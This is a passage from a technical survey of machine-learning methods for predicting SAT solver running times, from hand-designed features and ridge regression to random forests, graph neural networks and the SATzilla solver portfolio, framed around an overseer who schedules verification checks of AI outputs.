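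In SAT, each probe sets randomly chosen variables and propagates until it reaches a contradiction. Nudelman and colleagues record the average depth and call it an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of the tree's size. But in the small tree, the average depth is 1.75, and the base-2 logarithm of its size, 4, is 2. The average depth is too low for any tree with dead ends at different depths, because the average of the logarithms of different numbers is lower than the logarithm of their average.

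The difference can be large for lopsided trees. Suppose a tree has 20 forks, and at each one, one branch ends immediately and the other continues to the next fork, with both branches of the last fork ending. The tree has 21 dead ends, but the average depth of a probe is just under 2, which gives an estimate of about 2², or four. Individual probes underestimate the number of dead ends 15 times out of 16, but rare estimates as high as 2²⁰ raise the expected average to 21.

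A few probes can therefore miss the deep subtrees that produce long runs. The probe also chooses variables at random, whereas a solver chooses them carefully and may learn clauses, so the two search different trees. Still, on unsatisfiable random formulas, Leyton-Brown and colleagues predicted running time well from Knuth's estimate alone, as one would expect when the solver has to rule out the whole tree. For satisfiable formulas, the best single feature was again the quality of the assignments that short local searches reached.

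### Fitting the weights

For many years the group used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes the version used in their solver portfolio of the same name.

The first step is to replace each running time with its logarithm. Suppose a model predicts twice the true time for a one-second run and for a 1,000-second run. In seconds, the errors are 1 and 1,000, and least-squares fitting would give the larger error a million times as much weight. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both errors are 0.30.

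This choice affects what the prediction means. If two runs with identical features take 1 second and 10,000 seconds, the average of their logarithms corresponds to 100 seconds, but their average time is about 5,000 seconds. Someone who budgets computing time by adding up such predictions will therefore tend to allow too little.

The second step is forward selection. Starting with no features, the program repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the cross-validation error, which it measures by fitting the model on part of the training data and testing it on the rest, in rotation. It stops when no remaining feature reduces the error or when it reaches a set number of features. It then forms all products of pairs of selected features, including squares, and runs forward selection again on the larger list. With the settings of Hutter and colleagues, the first pass keeps 30 features, which have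 465 products and squares, and the second keeps at most 20 terms. Expanding all 138 features directly would give 9,591 products and squares.

The products matter because one feature's effect can depend on another. On random formulas, one of the most important terms in Leyton-Brown and colleagues' model multiplied the distance from the critical ratio, |c/v − 4.26|, by the average quality of assignments from short local searches.

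The last step finds a weight for each term. Let Φ be a matrix with one row per training instance and one column per term, and let y be the list of logarithmic running times. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

‖Φw − y‖² + δ‖w‖²,

the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty on the squared weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives (δI + ΦᵀΦ)w = Φᵀy, and therefore

w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy,

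where I is the identity matrix, ᵀ marks a transpose and Xu and colleagues set δ to 0.001. To predict a new instance, the program multiplies each term by its weight and adds up the results.

The penalty solves a problem caused by features that are nearly copies of each other, which are common in these lists. Suppose that three instances have the values −1, 0 and 1 on two identical features, and that their logarithmic times, after subtracting the mean, are also −1, 0 and 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly, including 1,000 and −999, but such huge opposing weights would give an absurd prediction for a new instance on which the two features differed slightly. Without the penalty, the formula fails because ΦᵀΦ has no inverse. With δ = 0.001, both weights are 2/4.001, or just under 0.5.

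Xu and colleagues also fitted separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, because running times behave differently in the two cases. Since nobody knows in advance which case applies, a classifier estimates the probability from the same features, and another function uses that estimate to weight the two predictions. Suppose the satisfiable model predicts 10 seconds and has a weight of 20 per cent, while the unsatisfiable model predicts 1,000 seconds and has a weight of 80 per cent. Averaging the base-10 logarithms gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, or about 400 seconds. For a verification query, the overseer would want to see both predictions as well as the average, since the short one applies if the design has a flaw and the long one if it has none.

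### Random forests

A linear model applies the same weights to every instance. This is a weakness when the training set mixes random formulas, puzzles and industrial designs, because a feature that indicates difficulty in one group may mean little in another. Data from one group then distorts predictions for the rest. In experiments by Hutter and colleagues on a varied set of optimization problems, one ridge regression model predicted a running time whose base-10 logarithm exceeded 10¹⁰⁰.

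A regression tree splits the data into parts and makes a separate prediction for each. It applies a series of tests, such as whether a feature is at most 5, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf. The prediction at a leaf is the average logarithmic running time of the training instances that reach it. To build the tree, the program tries every feature and every possible dividing point, picks the split that minimizes the total squared difference between each instance's logarithmic running time and its group's average, and repeats the process within each group.

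For example, four training instances might have values of 1, 2, 8 and 9 on some feature and logarithmic times of 0, 0.2, 3 and 3.2. Splitting between 2 and 8 gives two groups with average times of 0.1 and 3.1, and the squared differences from those averages total only 0.04. Splitting between 1 and 2 would leave a total of about 5.6, so the tree separates the two easy instances from the two hard ones. It can then use different features on each side, and Hutter and colleagues explain its strength on mixed sets this way.

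A single tree is unstable, since a small change in the data can produce different splits. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees that are deliberately made to differ. Hutter and colleagues used ten trees and let each split consider only a random half of the features. They also measured the forest's uncertainty by combining the disagreement between trees with the spread of training times inside the leaves. In their tests, forests gave the best predictions on every SAT set.

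A forest cannot predict a time outside the range of its training times, because every prediction is an average of those times. In the four-instance example, a new instance with a feature value of 100 lands in the same leaf as those with 8 and 9, so the tree predicts 10³·¹, or about 1,260 seconds, even if the true time is a year. Raising the value to 1,000 changes neither the prediction nor the stated uncertainty, because every dividing point lies within the range of the training data and all the trees therefore treat 100 and 1,000 alike.

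This prevents the ridge models' wild extrapolations but limits what an overseer can learn. If training runs were stopped after one hour and recorded as taking one hour, the forest may correctly place an output near the cutoff, but it cannot distinguish a check that needs two hours from one that will never finish.

### Runs that stopped at the cutoff

Training data for hard problems nearly always includes runs that reached a cutoff before the solver finished. Statisticians call these runs censored, because they give only a lower bound on the time the solver needed. Dropping them removes the hardest instances, and counting them as finished at the cutoff makes those instances look easier than they are. Either way, the model's predictions will be too low.

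Actuaries face the same problem when they estimate lifespans from records that include people who are still alive, and their methods can also be applied to solver runtimes. Xu and colleagues used a procedure that Schmee and Hahn published in 1979. It first fits a model that treats the cutoff as the true time. It then replaces each censored time with the model's average prediction for runs that last at least that long, fits the model again, and repeats until the values converge. Xu and colleagues report that both simpler approaches were significantly worse.

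For example, someone might stop a run after 1,200 seconds, which has a base-10 logarithm of 3.08. If the model predicts a logarithm of 3.0 for this instance, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.5, the part of the normal curve above 3.08 has a mean of about 3.45. The procedure therefore records the run as having taken about 2,800 seconds.

The imputed value depends strongly on the assumed curve. If the chance of a run exceeding x seconds fell as x^(−0.5), as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, the expected logarithm of the runtime for a run stopped at 1,200 seconds would be 3.95, which corresponds to about 8,900 seconds. There is no data to show which curve is right, because nobody observed the run beyond the cutoff.

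If every tree in a forest receives the same imputed value for a censored run, the trees' predictions vary too little and the forest becomes overconfident. Hutter and colleagues therefore made a small change to the procedure to preserve the uncertainty about the true time. Imputed values above the cutoff also raise the highest time that a forest can predict. Older forest methods from survival analysis do not assume a curve, but their estimates are undefined beyond the longest run that finished.

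Statistical corrections cannot recover instances that researchers leave out altogether. Xu and colleagues began with 4,811 competition formulas and kept only the 68 per cent or so that at least one of their seven solvers solved within 1,200 seconds. This made sense for choosing between solvers, since no choice would have helped on the rest. But an overseer who wants to recognize checks that will time out would need to keep the unsolved formulas.

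### Watching the start of a run

A forecaster can also start the solver and use its early behaviour. In 2001, Horvitz and colleagues used classification to predict from this behaviour whether a run would be long or short. Nudelman and colleagues prefer regression, partly because of how classification treats cases near the boundary. If the boundary is ten minutes, a classifier puts runs of nine and eleven minutes in different classes, but runs of eleven minutes and eleven days in the same class. This matters less to an overseer with a fixed cutoff, who mainly needs to know whether a check will finish before it.

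Haim and Walsh, in *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques*, made such forecasts for TiniSat, a clause-learning solver. They let it run until it had met 100 dead ends, ignored that stretch because it was too erratic, then restarted the solver and observed it over the next 2,000 dead ends. During this observation period they recorded how deep the search went, how far the solver jumped back after each dead end, and a running estimate of the size of the search tree. They also measured the formula's size, balance and graph statistics before the search and again after the observation period, by which time the solver might have permanently fixed some variables.

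Ridge regression turned these numbers into predicted running times for nine restart schedules. Each schedule had one model for satisfiable formulas and one for unsatisfiable formulas, and a classifier set the weights for combining the two predictions. The solver then switched to the schedule with the shortest predicted time. It kept the clauses it had already learned, so the observation period also helped solve the formula.

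One of their four data sets came from software verification and consisted of 471 formulas that check two versions of a short search routine written in C. The versions differ in a single line, and in one version that line lets the program read past the end of an array. An unsatisfiable formula rules out this error only for the array size and number of loop steps it covers.

Haim and Walsh excluded formulas that TiniSat solved before the observation period ended. Such a forecast is only useful for instances still unsolved after the first few seconds, but those are the ones an overseer has to decide about.

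The time a run has already taken also helps predict how much longer it will take. If the chance of exceeding x seconds falls as x^(−0.5), a run that has lasted an hour has an even chance of lasting at least three more hours, because 4^(−0.5) = 0.5. A run that has lasted two hours has an even chance of lasting at least six more.

### Learning the features

These methods and DistNet all use features that experts designed. A graph neural network instead takes the formula itself as input and learns its own features.

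The network represents the formula as a graph with a node for every literal and every clause, and gives each node a short list of numbers. In each round, it updates each clause's list by combining the lists of its literals, then updates each literal's list by combining the lists of the clauses that contain it with the list of its negation. After several rounds, the network pools all the lists and computes a prediction. Training adjusts the combining rules to reduce the prediction error. Renaming the variables does not change the prediction, and the time per round is proportional to the length of the formula.

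Learned measurements can also fail to distinguish a satisfiable formula from an unsatisfiable one. If six variables form a ring and each must differ from its two neighbours, alternating true and false satisfies all 12 clauses. If the same variables form two separate triangles with the same requirement, the formula also has 12 clauses but is unsatisfiable, as the example of x, y and z showed. In both formulas, every clause contains two literals and every literal appears in two clauses. If all literals start with the same numbers, and all clauses do too, the two formulas produce the same messages in every round, so the network must give both the same prediction.

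The older features can distinguish these formulas. If a tree-search probe sets one variable in a triangle to true, propagation makes the other two false, which violates the clause that requires one of them to be true. In the ring, the same probe assigns all six variables without a contradiction.

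## How accurate the predictions are on unseen instances

The basic test of a runtime predictor is to compare its predictions with the solver's actual times on instances held out of training. Leyton-Brown and colleagues did this for the solver march_hi on random 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables, using ridge regression and a random split into training and test formulas. The root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted base-10 logarithm of runtime was 0.31 when the ratio of clauses to variables ranged from 3.26 to 5.26, and 0.56 when every formula had the critical ratio of 4.26.

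An RMSE of 0.31 corresponds to a factor of about 2.0, and an RMSE of 0.56 to a factor of about 3.6. For a forecast of 100 seconds, one RMSE either way gives a range of about 49 to 204 seconds with the smaller error and about 28 to 363 seconds with the larger. If the errors are normally distributed, about two thirds of the actual times fall within these ranges.

The test at the critical ratio is harder because those formulas all have the same size and ratio, so any accuracy has to come from other features.

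An overseer usually needs to know only whether a check will finish before the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 1,200 seconds and the errors in log10 runtime are normally distributed with an RMSE of 0.56. A check predicted to take 100 seconds then has about a 3 per cent chance of timing out, and one predicted to take 600 seconds has about a 30 per cent chance. Reducing the RMSE to 0.31 lowers the 30 per cent to 17 per cent. Forecasts of this quality can sort a queue quite well, except for checks whose predicted time is within a small factor of the cutoff. A solver with heavy-tailed runtimes would time out more often than estimated here.

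### Why unsatisfiable formulas are easier to predict

Both march_hi models were considerably more accurate on unsatisfiable formulas than on satisfiable ones. The time needed to prove a formula unsatisfiable depends mainly on the size of the whole search tree, while the time needed to find a first solution depends on the order in which the solver happens to search.

Nudelman and colleagues found good evidence for this explanation when they compared two solvers, kcnfs and satz, on the same random formulas. The solvers' times were almost perfectly correlated on unsatisfiable formulas and almost entirely uncorrelated on satisfiable ones. They conjecture that the search tree that must be ruled out differs little between solvers, whereas how quickly a solver finds a solution depends on its own rules for choosing variables. An overseer with formulas like these might find a flaw sooner by switching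 solvers, but would not get a proof much sooner.

They also trained a separate kcnfs model for each class and measured the errors in seconds. With a varying ratio, the RMSE was 5.3 seconds for unsatisfiable formulas and 13.4 for satisfiable ones. At the critical ratio the order reversed, to 30.2 seconds for unsatisfiable formulas and 15.6 for satisfiable ones. Measuring in seconds probably explains much of the reversal. A forecast that is 20 per cent too low is off by 2 seconds on a ten-second run and by a minute on a five-minute run, and long runs are less common among satisfiable formulas. Unsatisfiable formulas may therefore be easier to predict relative to their running time and still account for most of the error in a budget of machine hours.

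At the critical ratio, the separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas each needed only one term to come within 10 per cent of the full model's RMSE on the training data. For satisfiable formulas, that term was the product of two measurements from short local searches, and for unsatisfiable formulas it was the square of the average depth at which random tree-search probes hit a contradiction. One feature per class was also enough for march_hi, with the results of short local searches used for satisfiable formulas and Knuth's estimate for unsatisfiable ones. Local search tries to reach a solution as directly as it can, so its early progress indicates how soon a tree search is likely to find one.

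Probes are not essential, however. On the formulas with a varying ratio, removing every probing and linear-programming feature raised the RMSE for kcnfs from 13.2 to 17.1 seconds. The remaining features only count and compare parts of the formula, although on this set they include the ratio itself, which accounts for much of the predictive accuracy.

### Uniform sets and mixed sets

Random 3-SAT is an unusually uniform test, because one simple procedure generates every formula. Hutter and colleagues tested six prediction methods on a much wider range of instances, using 11 solvers: five for SAT, four for mixed integer programming and two for the travelling salesperson problem. Mixed integer programming means finding the best value of some quantity under constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip through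 a set of cities. The 35 "instance distributions" in the paper's abstract are pairings of a solver with one of 17 sets of instances.

The team stopped any run that reached an hour of processor time and counted it as an hour. They divided each set into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The table gives the average RMSE for some of the pairings. The last four rows are for uniform sets, whose instances are all of one kind.

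| Solver and instances | Ridge regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, all SAT competition formulas | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| MiniSat, handmade formulas | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| MiniSat, industrial formulas | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| MiniSat, random formulas | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| CryptoMiniSat, industrial formulas | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| SAPS (local search), satisfiable random formulas | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| CPLEX, varied public integer programs | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 0.64 |
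| Gurobi, varied public integer programs | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| CPLEX, wildlife conservation plans | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| CPLEX, combinatorial auctions | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Concorde, randomly placed cities | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| LK-H, randomly placed cities | 0.61 | 0.67 |

On the mixed SAT sets, forests cut the error by a quarter to a half. MiniSat's runtimes on the full competition set varied by almost six orders of magnitude, but the forest's predictions were typically off by a factor of three. Errors were lower on formulas from hardware and software verification than on the general industrial set. The absurdly large error for ridge regression on the public integer programs comes from a few extreme predictions.

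On the uniform sets, the choice of method mattered much less, and ridge regression was slightly more accurate on three of the four. A single set of weights works well when all the instances are of one kind.

The same method can also predict the same solver's runtime with very different accuracy on different sets of instances. With a forest, the error for CPLEX was 0.64 (a factor of 4.4) on the public mixture and 0.02 (about 5 per cent) on the conservation plans. The forest's error for Gurobi on the public mixture was a factor of 15. No single accuracy figure therefore applies to these models in general, and an overseer would have to measure accuracy for their own solver and kind of output.

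Forecasts based on size alone are much less accurate. When Hutter and colleagues gave the forest only the numbers of variables and clauses, its error for MiniSat rose from 0.37 to 0.82 on random formulas and from 0.52 to 0.94 on industrial ones.

The experiment counts a timeout as one hour. This makes the prediction errors look smaller, because a forecast of one hour counts as exactly right for a formula that would have taken a month. The effect matters a good deal on the random formulas, where MiniSat's average was 2,497 seconds out of a possible 3,600, so more than a third of the runs must have lasted over half an hour. Counting timeouts this way does little harm for an overseer who only needs to know whether a check will time out, but the table does not measure how well anyone can predict times beyond an hour.

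The other is the solver's own randomness. If the runtimes of repeated SAPS runs on one formula followed an exponential distribution, that randomness alone would leave an RMSE of 0.56, so the forest's error of 0.66 would be close to the best possible.

### Guessing the answer without solving

Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas behave so differently that it would help a forecaster to know in advance which kind a formula is. In *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown trained a classifier to predict this. It used the same kinds of features as a runtime model and returned a probability that the formula was satisfiable. They used four sets of at least 20,000 formulas each and kept 15 per cent of each set for testing. Two sets were the random 3-SAT formulas, one with a varying ratio and one with a fixed ratio. The third encoded quasigroup completion, and the fourth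 encoded whether certain networks can be coloured so that no two neighbours share a colour. The table shows how often the classifier was right.

| Formulas | Satisfiable (%) | Unsatisfiable (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, varying ratio | 97.9 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Quasigroup completion | 98.0 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Random, critical ratio | 84.8 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| Graph colouring | 75.2 | 71.1 | 73.4 |

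The result at the critical ratio is the most surprising, because half of those formulas are satisfiable and the ratio doesn't help predict which ones. On both random sets, five features gave the same accuracy as all 84. The classifier was also right more often when its predicted probability was near 0 or 1.

Xu and colleagues used these probabilities to weight the predictions of separate runtime models for the two classes, as SATzilla later did, and called the result a hierarchical model. For march_dl on random formulas with a varying ratio, it reduced the RMSE from 0.396 to 0.306. An ideal rule that always picked the better of the two models would have reached 0.283. For the solver SatELite on quasigroups, the RMSE fell from 0.426 to 0.372, and the ideal rule would have reached 0.247. At the critical ratio the gains were tiny (0.420 to 0.413 for satz), and on graph colouring there were almost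 none.

Hierarchical models therefore help most where the classifier is accurate. On quasigroups, SatELite's running time was also easier to predict when the classifier was confident, so a classifier probability near one half can be a sign that the forecast for that instance is unreliable.

Even a classifier this good cannot replace the check in general. It computes the features and the guess in polynomial time, so if it were always right, it would solve SAT in polynomial time and prove that P equals NP. But this argument only shows that the classifier is wrong on some formulas. It could still be right nearly always on a familiar distribution, and there the practical objections to replacing the check matter more.

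If 100 of 10,000 verification queries involved a flawed design, and the classifier did as well as it did on random formulas at the critical ratio, it would label about 15 of the flawed designs as sound and about 1,170 of the 9,900 sound designs as flawed. The flaw rate among the designs it passed would fall from 1 per cent to below 0.2 per cent, but the overseer could not tell which 15 were flawed. The classifier's predictions also come without a certificate, which would be an input on which the circuit fails for "satisfiable" and a checkable proof for "unsatisfiable".

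An overseer could still use the predictions to decide which designs to check first. In this example, about 1,260 designs would be labelled "flawed", including 85 of the 100 that really are, so checking those first would find most of the flaws early. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar use in research. Someone who needs many satisfiable formulas for testing could solve a small sample, train a classifier on it and use the classifier to filter the rest, since a few wrong labels would do little harm.

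### Newer solvers and learned features

The solvers in these experiments are more than a decade old, and so was the program most researchers used to compute the features. *SAT Feature Analysis for Machine Learning Classification Tasks* reports that working or up-to-date implementations are lacking, which makes results hard to compare and reproduce. Shavit and Hoos (2024) rebuilt the standard program in *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*. They replaced its preprocessor and built-in solvers, changed the code to accept larger formulas, and set new time limits for each group of features.

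On formulas from recent SAT competitions, the new version reduced the RMSE of runtime predictions by up to 26 per cent and raised the accuracy of satisfiability guesses by up to 3 per cent. Part of a predictor can go out of date even if its users keep retraining the model, because formulas grow too large for the measuring program to process.

*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a collection of prediction tasks on graphs, provides the largest recent test. Its SAT part contains 107,866 formulas with running times for eleven solvers from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. About 31,000 of the formulas come from SAT competitions and 34,000 from a library for tuning solvers. Three generators produced the rest, including one that encodes attacks on cryptographic hash functions.

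The team compared two approaches. In the first, they gave the 2024 features to a random forest or to XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In the second, they used graph neural networks that received only the structure of the formula and no expert features. The table gives the RMSE on formulas with at most 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, with the best network in the last column.

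| Solver | Random forest | XGBoost | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissat | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| BreakIDKissat | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| KissatMABDC | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| AMSAT | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

As far as Stoll and colleagues know, this is the first time that anything has predicted running time better than the SATzilla features. The comparison favours the networks more than it appears to, because the last column shows the best network for each solver, chosen after the results were known. The team tried five kinds of network on up to three ways of drawing a formula as a graph, which gave 56 results for the four solvers. Only 10 of the 56 had a lower error than XGBoost, and some were much worse, with errors above 1.0. However, the same combination of network and graph was best for three of the four solvers, which suggests that the improvement is more than luck.

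The networks also ran out of memory on larger formulas, even on a high-end graphics processor, so the only results for those formulas come from the expert features. On the full collection, which includes formulas with millions of variables, the forest's errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.69, about the same as on the small formulas. Size did not make prediction harder as long as the training set also contained large formulas.

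These figures don't show that prediction has got worse since 2012, when the forest's error for MiniSat on competition formulas was 0.47, because the solvers and formulas are different and timeouts are scored differently. Stoll and colleagues counted a timeout as ten times the cutoff, so a forecast equal to the cutoff has an error of 1.0 on a run that timed out. Hutter and colleagues would have scored the same forecast as perfect. The new rule puts more weight on telling timeouts apart from runs that nearly timed out, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

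An RMSE also gives little information about how the errors are distributed across instances. If nine forecasts in ten were exactly right and the tenth was wrong by a factor of 100, the RMSE would be 0.63, almost the same as for the forests. An overseer could tolerate errors of a factor of four on every check, but might find it much worse if one check in ten was predicted to be quick and took a hundred times longer.

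### Instances unlike the training set

Training and test instances nearly always came from the same pool, which is the main objection to this record. Leyton-Brown and colleagues divided their formulas at random, as did Xu and colleagues, and cross-validation also draws both parts from one set. An overseer of AI outputs could not count on that. A new version of the producer may write different code or larger circuits, and the forecasts would then depend on a training set that no longer resembles the instances in the queue, a problem known as distribution shift.

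Randomly dividing a benchmark into training and test sets can hide a model's inability to predict running times for new kinds of formulas. Suppose a benchmark contains ten families of formulas, each from a different application, and running times are similar within a family. After a random split, nearly every test formula has relatives in the training set. A model that only identifies the family and returns its average time will score well, but it will have no basis for predicting times in an eleventh family. Competition sets do contain groups of related formulas, so some of the accuracy in the tables above may come from identifying families. Researchers would have to hold out whole families to measure how much, and none of the results above come from such a test.

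Leyton-Brown and colleagues ran the most careful test of predictions on larger formulas, though they predicted satisfiability rather than running time. They trained a classifier only on random formulas with 100 variables, which take milliseconds to solve, and tested it on formulas with up to 600 variables, which take up to a day. All the formulas had the critical ratio of clauses to variables, so about half were satisfiable at every size. The team limited the classifier to a decision tree with two questions and left out all probing features, because probes work unusually well on small formulas and would have made the effect of size harder to see.

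The tree first tests how far the values in the solution of the linear-programming relaxation are from the nearest whole number. If these distances vary more than is typical for formulas of that size, the tree predicts "satisfiable". Otherwise, it tests whether variables lean towards one sign, plain or negated, more than is typical. It predicts "satisfiable" if they do and "unsatisfiable" if they don't.

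The predictor's accuracy stayed above 65 per cent at every size, and statistical tests showed no sign of a decline. Accuracy varied among the three branches. A prediction of "unsatisfiable" was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, while a prediction of "satisfiable" after the second question was no better than chance. Restricting the predictor to small training formulas and two questions lowered its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points in total, and the team still found no decline with size after lifting both restrictions.

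This is encouraging, but the test relied on a formula generator, which an overseer might not have. The typical values of the two features change with formula size, so the team generated many new formulas at each new size and used them to rescale the features. An overseer who receives a few unusually large outputs from an AI system has no supply of similar ones from which to work out the new scale. The test also changed the size of the formulas but kept the rest of the distribution the same.

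Running-time forecasts can be much less accurate when the test set includes a kind of formula that was missing from the training set. In their work on hierarchical models, Xu and colleagues trained some models only on satisfiable formulas and others only on unsatisfiable ones, then tested each on a set containing both. For SatELite on quasigroups, the RMSE was 1.493 for the model trained on satisfiable formulas and 0.683 for the one trained on unsatisfiable formulas, compared with 0.426 for the model trained on both.

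These averages include formulas of the kind the model was trained on. About 41 per cent of the quasigroup formulas are unsatisfiable, so if the satisfiable ones contributed little to the 1.493, the error on the unsatisfiable ones was about 2.3, or a factor of about 200 in runtime. The worst case was sato, an older solver, for which training only on unsatisfiable formulas raised the error from 0.711 to 14.9.

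Training on only satisfiable or only unsatisfiable formulas increased the error far less for random formulas at the critical ratio. For satz, the error was 0.420 with the model trained on both kinds, 0.459 with the satisfiable model and 0.835 with the unsatisfiable one. With a varying ratio, the satisfiable model's error for satz was 5.5, compared with 0.385 for the model trained on both kinds. A likely reason is that nearly all satisfiable formulas in the varying set have ratios below 4.26 and nearly all unsatisfiable ones have ratios above it. A model trained on one kind therefore has to extrapolate to ratios outside its training data, whereas at a fixed ratio the two kinds have similar features.

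All these models used ridge regression, whose forecasts have no upper or lower limit. A forest would have avoided an error of 14.9 because its forecasts stay within the range of its training times. Its mistakes would not be easier to notice, though, because a forecast of less than a minute looks ordinary even when the check would take a week.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues trained random forests on runs with many solver settings and tested them on new instances run with new settings. They used CPLEX, which has 76 adjustable parameters, and Spear, a SAT solver with 26. The RMSE was still around 0.5. An overseer who expects to adjust a solver can therefore include its settings among the features and avoid training a new model after every change. However, the new settings came from the same range as the old ones, and the result does not extend to a solver that uses a different method.

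For modern solvers, it is uncertain how much accuracy a random forest loses when it is trained on one year's competition formulas and tested on the next year's. Shavit and Hoos provide only indirect evidence, since they compare two sets of features on recent formulas and do not follow one trained model through time. Stoll and colleagues use a single fixed split of their SAT formulas and report no separate results for later years or unfamiliar sources.

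An overseer could measure the accuracy of the predictions on the outputs they check themselves. Training on everything up to a certain date and testing on what came afterwards imitates the real task much better than a random split does. Each check that finishes would then add a new comparison between forecast and actual time. A check that times out gives only a lower limit on the actual time. If the forecast was ten minutes and the check was still running after an hour, the forecast was clearly wrong, but the exact size of the error is unknown.

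## Solver portfolios and what the competitions showed

Outside tests of runtime forecasts have been most thorough where the forecasts are used to choose between solvers. In 1976 John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem: given an instance and several algorithms, which one should run to minimize a quantity such as expected running time? The usual answer is to try every algorithm on a representative sample of instances and then use only the one with the best average. Xu and colleagues call this "winner-take-all" and argue that it led people to neglect solvers that are poor on average but excellent on particular instances.

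Suppose an overseer has two solvers and four instances, with these running times in seconds.

| Instance | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 |
| 2 | 800 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 600 |
| 4 | 900 | 40 |
| Average | 432.5 | 292.5 |

Solver B has the lower average, which makes it the single best solver. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that always picks the faster of the two, and it averages 25 seconds. Researchers use these two averages as the ends of a scale and measure a selector by its closed gap:

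(single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best).

A selector that picks the faster solver on every instance except the third takes 10, 30, 600 and 40 seconds, an average of 170. It closes 122.5/267.5 of the gap, or 46 per cent. A selector that does worse than always running solver B has a negative score. The score also depends on which mistakes a selector makes. If the selector above had made its one wrong choice on the fourth instance instead, it would have averaged 240 seconds and closed only 20 per cent of the gap, with the same three correct choices out of four.

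A selector may be unable to close the whole gap, because a solver's times are partly random. Suppose two copies of one solver differ only in their random seeds, and their times are exponentially distributed with an average of 100 seconds. The virtual best solver, which always gets the faster of the two runs, averages 50 seconds, but no selector can average less than 100 seconds without knowing in advance how the random choices will turn out.

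### Running every solver, or only one

Huberman, Lukose and Hogg introduced the term "algorithm portfolio" in 1997 for a strategy that doesn't require predicting running times. It runs several algorithms in parallel, possibly with unequal shares of processor time, and stops when one finishes. This gives some protection against heavy-tailed running times, since one solver's unusually long run doesn't hold up the others. Gomes and Selman studied the same strategy in 2001.

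If solvers A and B share one processor equally, each instance takes twice as long as the faster solver needs: 20, 60, 40 and 80 seconds. The average of 50 seconds closes 91 per cent of the gap, far more than the selector with one mistake does. But the slowdown grows with the number of solvers. With five more solvers that never finished first, the average would be 7 × 25 = 175 seconds, slightly worse than the selector's 170. Selection therefore becomes more attractive as the number of solvers grows.

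Xu and colleagues use "portfolio" for any strategy from running every solver to picking just one. Their system, SATzilla, comes close to picking just one. It runs two solvers for a few seconds each, then runs a third for the rest of the time.

### How SATzilla handles a formula

For the 2007 SAT competition, the team started with seven complete solvers that had each done best on some group of formulas in earlier competitions. SATzilla first runs its pre-solvers on a new formula for a short fixed time, before it measures anything. On random and handmade formulas, the solver March_dl04 ran first, for 5 seconds, and solved about 48 per cent of each kind in the team's collection. The local search solver SAPS then ran for 2 seconds and solved 29 per cent of the remaining random formulas, but only 5 per cent of the handmade ones. The team chose SAPS because its running times had almost no correlation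 with March_dl04's.

Formulas that pre-solving fails to solve take up to 7 seconds longer. But because pre-solving handles the easy formulas, SATzilla does not spend time measuring them, and the team could train the runtime models only on harder ones.

SATzilla next computed 48 features; the team had already excluded those that took longest to compute. This step took about 3 seconds for a typical random formula and an average of 14 seconds for industrial ones. SATzilla stopped computing features after 60 seconds, a limit it reached on 19 per cent of the industrial formulas. It then skipped the forecasts and ran a backup solver, which the team had chosen for its results on formulas that the pre-solvers could not solve and whose features took too long to compute.

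For all other formulas, SATzilla forecasts a running time for each solver and runs the one with the shortest forecast. If that solver crashes, it runs the next one on the list.

The team also tested every subset of the seven solvers on a separate set of formulas to decide which ones to offer the selector. Removing a solver can improve the results because the selector can no longer choose it by mistake. For the mixture of all three kinds of formula, the best subset left out Rsat, which on its own solved 70 per cent of the formulas that any of the seven could solve, the second-highest share. It kept Kcnfs06 and Zchaff_Rand, which had the lowest shares, at 50 and 51 per cent. A likely explanation is that other solvers handled most of the formulas on which Rsat was fast, while the two weak solvers were fast on formulas where the rest were slow.

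### Medals from 2003 to 2012

A team that tests its own selector can choose instances that suit it, even unintentionally. The SAT competitions prevented this because the organizers chose the formulas and ran the solvers. SATzilla first entered in 2003 and finished second in two categories and third in another.

In the 2007 SAT Competition, SATzilla competed against more than 30 solvers and won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. The version trained on random formulas won the random category that combined satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and came third on unsatisfiable random formulas. The version trained on handmade formulas won the combined and unsatisfiable handmade categories and came second on satisfiable handmade formulas. SATzilla won no medals on satisfiable random formulas, where local search solvers took all three. It had no local search solver to choose after its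 2-second pre-solving run, and a selector cannot be faster than the best solver available to it.

The industrial category contains the formulas closest to verification work, but the SATzilla team did not have time to enter a version trained for it. They built one after the deadline and ran it against that year's medal winners on their own computers. It solved 87 per cent of the formulas, compared with 82 per cent for the best medallist, and had the lowest average time. Two of the medallists still scored higher under the competition's scoring rules, which rewarded speed on each formula as well as the number solved. The seconds that SATzilla spends on pre-solving and computing features may have lowered its score.

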